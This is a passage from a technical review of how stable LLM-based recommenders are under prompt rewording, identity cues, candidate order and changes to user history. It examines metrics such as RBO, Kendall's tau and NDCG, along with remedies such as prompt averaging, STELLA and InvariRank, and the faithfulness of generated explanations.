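ReAct was the best of the 21 prompts on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama but the worst on GPT-4o-mini, where NDCG@3 fell from 0.432 to 0.369. Kusano and colleagues found that 21.5% of the GPT-4o-mini outputs under ReAct ranked three or fewer of the ten items, compared with 1.7% under the plain prompt. The test program kept the items the model had ranked and filled the remaining places at random, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that ReAct made the model worse at judging what people like. In another 1.4% of cases, the model produced no ranking after five retries, and the program substituted a random one. In one failed case,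 the model's output rejected all the candidates as unsuitable for the user.

The short lists explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it. If the program had replaced every short or missing list with a random order, and the affected users were otherwise typical, the expected loss would be 0.229 × (0.432 − 0.213), or about 0.050. The actual loss was 0.063. Random filling also does not lower the score of a list of exactly three items, because NDCG@3 counts only the first three places. Some of the loss must therefore have come from the model putting the wrong items first, or from the affected users being unusual.

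In the same experiment, Step-Back may have improved the rankings that Amazon's Nova Lite completed, even though the model's score fell from 0.389 to 0.348. Nova Lite returned no usable ranking for 39.6% of users, often because the prompt was too long. Random orders for those users would average 0.213, so the other 60.4% must have averaged about 0.44, which is above the model's baseline. The comparison is rough, since users whose prompts fitted may also have been easier to make recommendations for. A shorter prompt would be the remedy for Nova Lite, but it might do nothing for GPT-4o-mini.

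The required output format can matter as much as the prompting strategy. PO4ISR, a method published in 2024, uses an LLM to rank items for a browsing session, criticise its own errors and rewrite the prompt accordingly. Tiwari, Rekha and Mundotiya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Analysis of PO4ISR*, reran it with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 20 candidates per session. The original prompt asks for item names, which a second program then matches to the candidates. That program could read a number in a name as a rank, turning "Pack of 48" into rank 48. In a sample of 100 failures, they attributed 45 to this kind of confusion.

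They then wrote two prompts that ask only for the positions of the items in the candidate list. The table shows HR@1, the share of sessions in which the right item came first.

| Prompt | Films | Video games | Product bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, asks for names | 0.211 | 0.260 | 0.193 |
| First positions-only prompt | 0.150 | 0.350 | 0.170 |
| Second positions-only prompt | 0.260 | 0.333 | 0.140 |

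Tiwari and colleagues conclude from the improvement on games that the model's reasoning had been sound and that the main problem had been how its output was read. The other columns do not fit this explanation well. Quantities such as "Pack of 48" appear mainly in the bundles data, so positions should have helped most there, yet both new prompts lowered the score. The two new prompts' scores also differ by 0.11 on films, although both prompts ask for the same kind of output, so something besides the format affected the results.

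They do not give the number of test sessions. If there were 100 and the two runs were independent, the improvement on games would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Even so, this kind of failure is easy to check for, because an operator can count unreadable outputs without knowing which item is right.

### Rewording compared with a stated age or gender

To test whether a fact about the user changes a list of recommendations, we need to know how much the list would change without that fact. Gan and Dong (2026) made this comparison in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*. They gave an LLM 25 films or songs that a user had liked and asked for 30 new ones, without giving it a list of candidates. They repeated the request with one added sentence stating the user's recorded gender, age group or both. As a control, they ran three versions that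 reworded the instruction without mentioning identity. One of these began "Choose movies this viewer is likely to enjoy" instead of "Use the viewing history below".

The experiment covered up to 600 users from each of two datasets, MovieLens for films and Last.fm for music. Gan and Dong measured drift as one minus rank-biased overlap (RBO) over the first 20 titles, with p = 0.9. They used a version of RBO that extends the agreement at depth 20 to the unseen part of the lists, so two identical lists have a drift of zero.

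| Dataset and model | Drift from paraphrases | Drift from identity sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.076 |
| MovieLens, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.464 | 0.526 | 0.062 |
| MovieLens, Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.522 | 0.070 |
| Last.fm, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.611 | 0.638 | 0.027 |
| Last.fm, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.583 | 0.616 | 0.033 |
| Last.fm, Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 0.624 | 0.048 |

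Two lists that share half their titles at every depth have a drift of 0.5. Rewording the instruction alone produced roughly that much drift, even with recent models. GPT-5.6 Terra drifted more than Qwen3-8B, a far smaller open-weight model, on both datasets. Without the control, a tester would have attributed the whole drift of 0.571 to the identity sentence, although paraphrases alone accounted for 0.495.

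The paraphrases are an imperfect control. One tells the model to infer the viewer's preferences first, which could count as a change of strategy. All three reword the instruction, whereas the identity condition only adds a sentence to it. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one giving the month the viewer joined, would have been a closer match.

Gan and Dong also measured the direction of the change. For each title, they subtracted its popularity among all users from its popularity within the user's group, on a scale where the group's favourite scores 1. Adding the identity sentence raised the average difference by 0.055 to 0.068 in all six settings, so the lists moved towards titles that the group favours more than other people do. This is better evidence of stereotyping than the drift alone, although the paper gives no corresponding figure for the paraphrases. It also reports no accuracy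 for the lists generated without the identity sentence, so we can't tell whether adding it made the recommendations better or worse.

Gan and Dong held the sampling settings fixed, but they do not report running the original prompt a second time, so some of the drift from paraphrases may be ordinary variation between runs. That variation should inflate both columns of the table about equally, so it does not explain why the identity sentence produced more drift in every setting. However, it is unclear how much of the 0.45 to 0.61 comes from the wording.

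### How much changes with no rewording at all

Motger, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs*, measured the variation that Gan and Dong left out, but in a different domain, mobile apps. They asked ten LLMs to recommend 20 apps for each of 100 tasks, such as building photo collages. They gave each model the identical prompt ten times per task, at its default settings.

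The four proprietary models had a mean RBO of 0.804 between runs, again with 20 items and p = 0.9, while the six open-weight models averaged 0.594. Over ten runs, the number of different apps recommended per task could range from 20, if every run produced the same apps, to 200, if no app was repeated. Mistral Large recommended 36 different apps on average, and Llama 4 Scout recommended 94.

The highest average, 0.883 for Mistral Large, is slightly above 0.878, the maximum for the truncated RBO formula at this depth. Motger and colleagues must therefore have used a rescaled or extended version, which makes their figures roughly comparable with Gan and Dong's. On that scale, identical prompts produced a drift of about 0.20 on proprietary models, well below the 0.46 to 0.61 that GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed under paraphrase. This suggests that changing the wording has an effect beyond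 the variation seen when a prompt is repeated, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of request.

The consistency of the rankings depends heavily on what is requested. Across all ten models, the RBO between identical runs was 0.905 for streaming music and only 0.298 for changing fonts. Motger and colleagues point out that a few well-known apps dominate music streaming, while no app dominates font changing. This fits the earlier discussion of margins, since even small disturbances change the order when dozens of apps are nearly tied, but not when a few are far ahead. A noise floor measured on popular requests would therefore be far too low for unusual ones.

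In the same study, Motger and colleagues also tested an instruction that should change the list. They ran a separate set of 16 tasks with and without a ranking criterion in the prompt, such as cost or privacy. On these tasks, repeated runs of the same prompt on the proprietary models had a mean RBO of 0.823, while lists with and without a criterion had a mean of 0.607. Adding a criterion therefore changed the lists more than rerunning the prompt did. When the criterion was security and privacy, five of the ten models put the encrypted messenger Threema in their top five for keeping up with friends, though none had named it without the criterion.

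Motger and colleagues did not check whether the new apps met the added criterion, and there is some reason to doubt that the apps did. Adding a criterion reduced the similarity between repeated runs by an average of 0.038 across all ten models, with the largest reductions for security, customisation, user ratings and price. The researchers suggest that the models lack reliable information about such properties and improvise. A test that checked only whether the list had changed would count improvised recommendations as successes.

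### Typing errors, languages and dialect

Real subscribers misspell words and write in many languages. Sah and colleagues tested a narrow version of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old model. They asked it for 25 titles for "a fan of" one of 1,000 film directors or 1,000 musicians. They then added an attribute, such as "an African fan of", and measured how similar the new list was to the neutral one. They measured unfairness as the gap between the highest and lowest average similarity across the attribute's values. For music, the gap in Jaccard similarity between continents was 0.136, and the lists for African fans differed most from the neutral ones.

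Sah and colleagues report that misspelling the attribute, for example as "Afrian" or "Africcan", made the disparity worse. In French, "African" and "Asian" remained at a disadvantage compared with "American". The disparity therefore does not seem to depend on one exact spelling or language. The experiment provides little evidence about robustness to ordinary typing errors, however, because the misspellings were all in the attribute, not in the description of what the user wants, and the researchers did not measure accuracy.

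The French results have another problem, because Gemini mixed French and English film titles in its recommendations. A program that compares titles as text would count *Jaws* and its French title, *Les Dents de la mer*, as two films. Matching titles to catalogue entries first could remove some of the apparent change. A fair test across languages would include this step and have fluent speakers confirm that the translated requests mean the same thing.

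None of the studies in this section varied dialect. Testing it would take the same care, because a regional phrase may have no exact equivalent in the standard language, and a writer's dialect may reveal something about their identity. If a model recommended different films to someone who wrote in a dialect, the tester would have to distinguish a failure to understand the request from the kind of stereotyping that Gan and Dong found.

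### Averaging prompts and training for consistency

An operator's simplest remedies are to ask for item positions instead of names, reject incomplete rankings and leave out any fact that should not influence the result. Gan and Dong propose a more elaborate correction for sentences that state the user's identity. It keeps the first five titles in place and reorders the rest, moving down those that are especially popular in the user's group. This reduced the average shift towards the group's favourites from 0.061 to 0.023, with little change in NDCG. But a service that does not want gender to affect the list could delete the sentence instead, so the correction is useful mainly when the prompt needs the attribute for some other purpose.

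The service can reduce the effect of wording more generally by sending several paraphrases of the same request and averaging each film's score, or its position if the model returns only an order. Suppose each wording adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ to a film's score. The error in the average over m wordings then has standard deviation σ/√m, so four paraphrases halve it but require four times as many requests. Averaging can't remove an error that all the wordings share, such as one caused by the model misclassifying *Memento* as a comedy. The paraphrases must also have the same meaning, or the average will combine answers to different questions.

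Kusano and colleagues tested a related method, which runs one prompt several times, then gives the LLM all the answers and asks for a final ranking. On GPT-4.1-mini, this raised NDCG@3 from 0.516 to 0.543 for Step-Back but lowered it from 0.550 to 0.522 for Rephrase. With 160 users, neither difference is strong evidence of an effect. They did not test averaging over different wordings or measure whether the combined list was more stable. Motger and colleagues also suggested combining runs but did not try it. Averaging over paraphrases is therefore reasonable but has little direct support from these recommender experiments.

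Consistency training changes the model itself. The developer collects pairs of equivalent prompts, x and x′, and trains the model to minimise

recommendation error + λ × D(P(· | x), P(· | x′)),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and λ sets how much consistency counts. Unlike averaging, this adds no cost when the service is running. It does require access to the model's internal parameters, which rules out most proprietary models, and a supply of reliable paraphrases. None of the studies above trained a recommender in this way.

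A model trained this way could reduce the consistency term to zero by ignoring the subscriber's request and ranking every film by popularity. The recommendation error might not prevent this, because popular films are often good guesses for the hidden item. The training data therefore needs pairs of requests that look alike but call for different lists, such as "nothing gory" and "nothing scary", with a penalty if the model treats them the same. Someone also has to decide which requests are equivalent. If a developer labels "films I might like" and "the best films for me" as paraphrases, the model will be trained to ignore a difference that some subscribers intended.

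## Sensitivity to the order of the candidates

It is easy to check whether two prompts list the same 25 films, whereas people can disagree about whether two requests mean the same thing. A subscriber never sees the order in which the service lists the candidates for the model. If that order is arbitrary and her recommendations change with it, the recommender has a fault.

### How a set becomes a sequence

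A listwise reranker ranks a set of candidate films, but its prompt has to list them in some order. Most LLM rerankers are decoder-only models, which represent each token using only that token and the ones before it. In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) identify two ways this design lets the order of the list affect a film's score.

The order of the candidates can affect their scores in two ways. First, earlier films influence later ones. If the prompt lists *Heat* before *Zodiac*, the model can take *Heat* into account when it processes *Zodiac*, but not the other way round. Second, many models use rotary positional embeddings, which make the attention between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. The last film in the prompt is further from the viewing history than the first, so the history may influence its score differently.

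The labels in front of the candidates can also affect the model's choice. A model that tends to answer "A" will favour whichever film has that label, wherever it appears in the list. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on matching résumés to jobs, therefore shuffles the labels separately from the résumés.

### Favoured positions, reversals and circular preferences

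Position bias is the influence of a candidate's position in the prompt on its rank in the output. One way to measure it is to shuffle the candidates many times and record how often the film in each position reaches the top five. With 25 candidates and no position bias, the expected rate is 5/25, or 20%, for every position.

Favoured positions differ between models. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Stable Recommender Systems*, found that GPT-3.5 performed almost at its worst when the right item came last in the prompt. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, put films near the start of the prompt in its top five less often than later ones. A correction fitted to one model may therefore make another worse.

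A reranker can also be unstable without favouring any position on average. Suppose two rerankers each order three films after three different shuffles.

| | Reranker A | Reranker B |
|---|---|---|
| First shuffle | *Heat*, *Zodiac*, *Memento* | *Heat*, *Zodiac*, *Memento* |
| Second shuffle | *Heat*, *Zodiac*, *Memento* | *Zodiac*, *Memento*, *Heat* |
| Third shuffle | *Zodiac*, *Heat*, *Memento* | *Memento*, *Heat*, *Zodiac* |
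| Share with *Heat* above *Zodiac* | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Share with *Zodiac* above *Memento* | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Share with *Heat* above *Memento* | 3/3 | 1/3 |

Reranker A reverses one pair in one shuffle, and its first list is a fair summary of all three lists. Reranker B puts *Heat* above *Zodiac*, *Zodiac* above *Memento* and *Memento* above *Heat*, each in two shuffles out of three. No single ranking agrees with all three of these majorities, although each of B's lists is coherent by itself.

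B's lists do not show whether it favours a position. If each prompt listed the films in the same order as B's list, B copied its input, which is extreme position bias. If the winning film was first in one prompt, second in another and third in the last, B chose once from each position.

### Three measures of consistency

In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He define three measures for lists produced from the same candidates presented in different orders. Let q be the share of shuffles in which one film ranks above another.

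- Listwise output consistency (LOC) is the average Kendall's tau between all pairs of lists. It is 0.56 for reranker A and −0.33 for B.
- Global preference inconsistency (GPI) compares the shares with the single ranking that fits them best. For each pair of films, it takes the share of shuffles that contradict that ranking, then averages over the pairs. It is 0.11 for A and 0.44 for B.
- Pairwise preference instability (PPI) divides the prompt into regions, such as head, middle and tail, and calculates q separately for each combination of regions the two films can occupy. A pair's instability is the highest of these shares minus the lowest, and PPI is the average over pairs. If *Heat* always beats *Zodiac* when it is near the start and *Zodiac* near the end, and always loses when they trade places, the pair scores 1.

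In the experiments, all three measures put the methods in the same order for every model and dataset. This agreement is partly arithmetic. With M shuffles,

LOC = (M × mean of (2q − 1)² − 1) / (M − 1),

so LOC depends on the same shares as GPI.

Despite its name, GPI also mostly counts ordinary reversals. Reranker A has a GPI above zero without any circular preference. For the untrained Llama model in the table below, the LOC of 0.636 implies that reversals alone would produce a GPI of at least 0.096. The reported GPI is 0.115, so circular preferences can add little.

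PPI is harder to interpret. Three regions give nine combinations, so 20 shuffles produce only about two lists for each, and a single reversal can move a share from 1 to 0.5. The reversal may have come from the neighbouring films rather than the positions of the pair. PPI is still useful for comparing methods tested in the same way, but a value of 0.48 means little by itself.

### A better hit rate with less consistent lists

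Bito, Ren and He tested three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on MovieLens films and Amazon books. A conventional retriever chose 15, 25 or 50 candidates, and each method ranked every candidate set 20 times, with the candidates in a different order each time. The rankings came from the probabilities of the candidates' labels, not from generated text, so temperature has no effect and an untrained model returns the same list whenever it gets the same prompt.

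They compared the untrained models with three remedies. Bootstrapping ranks three shuffled copies of the candidates and combines the results by a Borda count, which gives each film points for its place in each list. In sequential selection, the model picks the best film, that film is removed, the rest are shuffled, and the model picks again. The third remedy adapts STELLA, a method by Ma and colleagues for correcting position bias. The table shows the results for Llama on films with 25 candidates.

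| Method | HR@5 | PPI | GPI | LOC | Model calls per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.556 | 0.478 | 0.115 | 0.636 | 1 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.548 | 0.299 | 0.083 | 0.748 | 3 |
| Adapted STELLA | 0.592 | 0.833 | 0.365 | 0.118 | Up to 10 |
| Sequential selection | 0.563 | 0.197 | 0.059 | 0.827 | 25 |

Twenty-five films form 300 pairs. A tau of 0.636 means that two lists from the untrained model order about 55 of those pairs differently. The number is 26 with sequential selection and 132 with STELLA, which is not far from the 150 expected for two random orders. STELLA had the best HR@5 and the worst consistency for all three models on both datasets.

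In the film tests with Llama, STELLA also spread the top-five places more evenly across the prompt positions than the untrained model did. An even spread is weak evidence of reliability, however, because ordering the films at random would produce a perfectly even one.

### Whether the first five places change too

Kendall's tau gives every swap the same weight, including swaps far below the five films a subscriber sees. This matters especially for STELLA, which Ma and colleagues designed to find one right item. They first place known right answers at every position in the prompt and record which position the model ranks first. This gives a table T, where T(i, j) is the probability that the model ranks position j first when the right item is at position i. STELLA starts by giving every candidate the same probability of being right. After each ranking, it multiplies the probability of the candidate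 at position i by T(i, j), where j is the position ranked first, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Then it shuffles the candidates and repeats.

The updates use only the position of the winner. Films that never win differ only in the positions they happened to occupy when other films won, so their order reflects little of the subscriber's taste. Of the 300 pairs, 190 include no film from the top five. Tau could therefore be low even if the films the subscriber sees never changed.

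If the first five places were fixed and the other 20 films were in random order, tau would average 110/300, or 0.37. The reported tau of 0.118 is much lower, so the instability must reach the top five.

*One Pass, Any Order* measured this directly in a slightly different set-up, again with Llama-3.2-3B and 25 films.

| Method | HR@5 | Kendall's tau | Top-five agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.480 | 0.536 | 0.666 |
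| Bootstrapping | 0.499 | 0.689 | 0.660 |
| Adapted STELLA | 0.514 | 0.118 | 0.217 |
| Sequential selection | 0.499 | 0.771 | 0.748 |

If agreement means the share of the five films that two lists have in common, two random lists would score 0.20, so STELLA's top five was almost as changeable as a random draw. Bootstrapping made the whole list much steadier but not the first five places, so the full-list tau was a misleading measure of its effect.

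STELLA's better hit rate is also hard to interpret, because neither paper reports the score of a random order. If each set contained three relevant films, a random order would have an HR@5 of 0.50 and an HR@10 of 0.80. In *One Pass, Any Order*, STELLA scored 0.51 and 0.79, and the untrained model 0.48 and 0.73. The untrained model may have ranked these films worse than chance, and STELLA may have improved the hit rate mainly by scrambling its output. For books in the consistency experiment, a random order would have scored at least 0.20, and every method scored between 0.21 and 0.26.

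The contrast between hit rate and consistency is therefore real, but it does not show that STELLA's recommendations were good and merely unstable. A random baseline and the number of relevant items per set would help determine whether they were good.

### Contradictions within one run

Some rerankers compare candidates two at a time, and another program builds the list from the results. In a single run, such a reranker can rank *Heat* above *Zodiac*, *Zodiac* above *Memento* and *Memento* above *Heat*, a contradiction called a circular triad. A listwise reranker can't produce a circular triad in one run, because a list is already an order. Such contradictions appear only when someone combines several of its lists, as with reranker B.

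Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured contradictions within a run separately from variation between runs. For the first they used the coefficient of consistency,

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triads) / (largest possible number),

which is 1 when there are no contradictions and close to 0 when the answers are coin tosses. For the second they used Kendall's tau between the final rankings of two runs. A program that drew a new random order for each run, and answered every comparison from it, would have a perfect ζ and unrelated rankings. One that repeated the same circular answers every time would have a low ζ and identical rankings.

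Three small models judged which of two households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients should come first. For families seeking housing, about 3% of Llama-3-8B's triples were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), giving a ζ of 0.867, compared with about 5% and a ζ of 0.793 for Qwen2.5-7B. Yet Qwen's final rankings varied less, with a tau of 0.930 compared with Llama's 0.880. Qwen had the highest tau on all four datasets and the lowest ζ on three.

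On two datasets, however, Qwen's lead in tau was only about 0.001. Each tau also comes from only two runs, which compared different random samples of 40% of the pairs, so it reflects the sampling as well as any change in the model's judgments. The results support measuring both properties but are weaker evidence that Qwen's judgments are steadier. None of the tasks involved recommendation.

Position bias can itself produce a low number of circular triads. In *LLM-RankFusion*, Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2024) had older models compare every pair among 100 text passages twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie when the answers conflicted. Gemma-7B averaged fewer than one circular triad per query, while GPT-4 averaged 79. But Gemma strongly favoured one of the two positions, which turned many of its comparisons into ties. When Zeng and colleagues also counted inconsistent triads that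 contained ties, Gemma had 13,483 and GPT-4 had 4,528.

The sorting algorithm can also make the results depend on the candidates' starting order. With GPT-4 making the comparisons, bubble sort scored an NDCG@10 of 0.720 when it started from a search engine's ranking, but 0.396 when it started from a deliberately difficult order with the best passages near the bottom. In bubble sort, a wrong comparison can stop a good passage from moving up. Heapsort, which compares different pairs, fell only from 0.735 to 0.727.

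### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to list the candidates in the same order every time, for instance alphabetically. The subscriber then gets the same recommendations whenever the other inputs are the same, so a repeat test will show no instability. However, alphabetical order always puts *Zodiac* near the bottom of the prompt, which may help or hurt its chances. The retriever's own order is a more natural choice because it carries information, but Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) found in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* that it was not consistently the best order for ranking passages.

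Shuffling and averaging require no access to the model's parameters, and the calls can run in parallel. Sequential selection is slow because the calls must run one after another, though a service that shows ten films could stop after ten calls. Bito, Ren and He (2025) compared the two methods in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, using the larger Llama-3.3-70B and 20 candidates.

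| Method | Tau between shuffles, films | Recall@5, films | Tau between shuffles, books | Recall@5, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Average of three shuffles | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Sequential selection | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Averaging achieved most of the gain in consistency with 3 calls instead of 20, without reducing accuracy. Sequential selection improved recall on films but reduced it on books. Choosing five films per step cut the calls to four but lowered tau to 0.67 and recall to 0.60. Llama generated these rankings as text with some randomness, so part of the disagreement may not be due to order.

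Consistency training can target the order of the candidates as well as the wording of the prompt. Frohmann and colleagues train a model to score each passage correctly while penalising the variance of its score across two orders of the same passages. The set of passages scoring above a threshold was more stable with one call to the trained model than with the average of ten calls to an untrained one. Five trained models were about equally accurate, with NDCG@10 scores within 0.010 of each other, but they differed in stability, with the average overlap between the sets they kept after reshuffling ranging from 0.66 to 0.84. A film service that shows only films above a certain score would face the same problem, although Frohmann and colleagues did not test recommenders.

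InvariRank, the method in *One Pass, Any Order*, stops the tokens of one film from attending to those of another and gives every film the same position relative to the viewing history. Each score then depends only on the history and the film itself, as in pointwise reranking, but the service needs only one call for the whole list.

InvariRank should be compared with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, because training alone raised Llama's tau on films from 0.536 to 0.886. InvariRank raised tau further, to 0.988, and top-five agreement from 0.839 to 0.991, but NDCG@10 fell from 0.849 to 0.817. With Mistral on books, NDCG@10 fell more, from 0.462 to 0.417. Blocking attention between films contributed most to the stability, giving a tau of 0.919 by itself, while equalising the positions alone gave 0.539. However, the model can no longer compare candidates, so it can't, for example, move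 down the second of two nearly identical films.

Switching to a newer model may reduce the problem on its own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer through the four options of multiple-choice questions and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. When the models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Telling models to reason step by step usually reduced the gap, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was less biased in its thinking mode. Size did not eliminate the bias, since GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese.

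These results make it risky to assume that current frontier models are as unstable as the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models in the film tests. But they do not show that frontier models rank films consistently. The gap measures only how much a model favours a position on average, so reversals that cancel out do not affect it. A multiple-choice question also has one right answer, which is often clearly better than the others, whereas many of the 25 films may be nearly tied.

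## Unstable reasoning and explanations

The tests of wording and candidate order compared lists of items. Many LLM recommenders also generate text, either a summary of the user's tastes before the ranking or a reason for each film after it. This text can change while the list stays the same, and it can be wrong about the film, the user or how the system made its choice.

### Four kinds of failure

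| Failure | Example | How a tester could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons differ between runs | The service recommends *The Fugitive* twice, once because the subscriber likes chases and once because she likes wrongly accused heroes | Repeat the identical request and compare the reasons |
| The inferred preference differs | One run records "suspense without bloodshed", another "violent crime" | Compare the recorded preferences |
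| The explanation does not support the item | The service recommends *Heat* as a gentle film without gunfire | Check the explanation against the film and the request |
| The explanation did not cause the choice | The stated reason is that she enjoyed *Memento*, but the ranking would be the same if she had never watched it | Remove *Memento* from her history and rank again |

Differences in the stated reasons are often harmless, since the subscriber may like both chases and wrongly accused heroes. A change in the inferred preference is more serious because the two recorded tastes would lead to different film recommendations, and the service may reuse them.

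An explanation can fail to support an item because it gets the facts wrong. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) checked explanations from six models statement by statement and found that fluent text was often inaccurate. An explanation can also be accurate but conflict with the user's interests, such as one that praises a film's realistic wounds to someone who asked for nothing gory. According to *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026), existing faithfulness measures miss this second kind of failure.

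Two published checks on explanations do not establish what produced the recommendation. *HELM* (2026), an evaluation framework, defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasons for the recommendation, but its automated check compares the explanation with the item's catalogue data. An explanation could therefore pass by citing true facts that played no part in the ranking. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) compares explanations with the reasons users gave, which tests how well the system infers users' reasons but not how it chose the item. Asking users whether an explanation convinces them doesn't help either, because explanations can persuade people without being factual, as *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes.

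### Right film, wrong account of the user

Suppose the hidden film is *Zodiac*, about the hunt for a serial killer. One run's explanation is that the subscriber likes patient detective work and dislikes gore. Another's is that she likes films about serial killers, especially bloody ones. Both runs could rank *Zodiac* first and score a perfect NDCG. But if later candidates include *All the President's Men*, about two newspaper reporters, and *Saw*, a gory horror film, the two explanations lead to opposite rankings of those films.

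A model can also describe a user correctly and then rank items poorly. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write a profile of each user from 50 films in the user's history. They then added a sentence about something the user wanted to avoid, such as films in which the dog dies. Using only the profile and each film's title and description, the model scored 100 films, half of which contained the unwanted element. Across all pairs of one film with the element and one without, AUC is the share in which the film with the element ranks higher, so it should fall after the sentence is added.

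Across 94 topics and ten users, AUC fell by an average of 0.027, or about 67 pairs. For films in which the dog dies, it fell by 0.001, or about three pairs. The added sentence was correct by design, yet it barely changed the ranking. When Zhou and colleagues also told the model whether each film contained the unwanted element, the average fall for content warnings grew from 0.017 to 0.172. Much of the problem was therefore that the model lacked information about the films, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the profile.

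### Explanations after a change in the history

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, measured how much explanations vary when a user's history changes. They created 200 artificial products in seven categories, and users with 10 to 50 interactions each. The LLM received a history and a recommended product and had to explain the recommendation. The researchers then altered the history in five ways, each at five levels of severity:

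- Noise injection adds one to five random items, like accidental clicks.
- Temporal shuffle randomises the order of some or all interactions.
- Behaviour dilution adds items from categories the user rarely visits, as might happen on a shared account.
- Category drift replaces up to half the history with items from other categories.
- Missing values removes up to about half of the ratings, dates and category labels.

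With 20 test users, this produced 500 pairs of explanations per model. The overall score is a weighted average of four measures, each equal to 1 for identical texts. Word similarity compares how often each word occurs. Keyword stability is the Jaccard similarity of the important terms. Phrasing uses BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts shared word sequences. The fourth compares length.

| Model | Overall | Word similarity | Keywords | Phrasing | Length |
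|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.532 | 0.638 | 0.512 | 0.405 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.519 | 0.612 | 0.489 | 0.387 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.492 | 0.583 | 0.461 | 0.362 | 0.698 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.492 | 0.579 | 0.458 | 0.358 | 0.695 |

The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.04 (8%) higher than the two smallest models. Severity had an even smaller effect, as the average score fell from 0.533 at the mildest level to 0.524 at the most severe. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models capture broad preferences and do not depend on individual records.

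Ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern. The similarity score was 0.538 after adding one random item and 0.526 after adding five. The score was already almost half below its maximum with one added item, and four more barely lowered it, so most of the loss may have little to do with the added items. A model that explained the same unchanged history twice might also score about 0.54. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the instability comes from the altered histories.

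The results grouped by severity average 0.526 and those grouped by model average 0.509, although both should summarise the same explanations. This difference is larger than the reported effect of severity.

### Similar words and similar reasons

Three of the four measures ignore word order, and none compares meanings directly. For example, the original explanation might be "You like tense films and avoid gory ones".

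| New explanation | Word similarity | Same reason? |
|---|---|---|
| "You like gory films and avoid tense ones" | 1.00 | No, the opposite |
| "Suspense suits you, bloodshed does not" | 0.14 | Yes |

The reversed explanation would also get perfect keyword and length scores, and only its BLEU score would fall. *FIRE* (2025) similarly warns that word-overlap metrics can penalise valid paraphrases and reward text that doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. The *RobustExplain* scores therefore measure stable phrasing more than stable reasoning.

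Comparing embeddings, which represent whole texts as numbers, handles synonyms better but can miss negation. Zhou and colleagues also tested a ranker that ordered films by how closely their embeddings matched the profile's. Adding a sentence to the profile about what the user did not want raised the AUC of the unwanted films by 0.047. They suspect that any mention of a topic, favourable or not, moves the profile's embedding closer to that topic. An embedding-based test of explanations might therefore treat "avoids gore" and "loves gore" as similar. Reducing each explanation to separate likes and dislikes, such as "prefers suspense" and "avoids gore", and comparing those would be safer, although extracting them can introduce errors.

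Even a perfect measure of meaning would not show whether an explanation should have stayed the same. One accidental click should not change the explanation, but replacing half the user's history probably should. *RobustExplain* gives a lower score to a model that changes its explanation in the second case.

In one of the paper's examples, the explanation cites a recent trend towards summer clothing before the user's history is shuffled, and the user's overall fashion preferences afterwards. This change is sensible, because the shuffled history no longer supports a claim about recent trends. In another example, sports items are added to a beauty shopper's history, and the model then justifies a skincare product partly by her "active lifestyle", which is a mistake if someone else in the household bought the sports items. Both changes lower the score. Zhang and colleagues accept that a score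 near 0.50 is not necessarily a failure, since explanations should change when preferences really change. A more useful test would specify in advance which claims should stay the same after each alteration.

### Rewording tests outside recommendation

Problems with a known solution make it easier to decide what should stay the same. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs on 19 science and mathematics problems, each in eight versions: the original, a paraphrase, one with the facts reordered, a longer one, a shorter one, one presented as an academic problem, one presented as a business problem, and one that added a contrast with a different scenario. The researchers acknowledge that the last version does not strictly preserve the meaning.

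Each solution's score was the similarity between its embedding and that of a reference solution. A response counted as stable if its score differed by less than 0.05 from the score for the original version.

| Model | Stable responses | Mean absolute change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| Hermes-4-70B | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 67.1% | 0.109 |
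| gpt-oss-20b | 27.0% | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5% | 0.143 |

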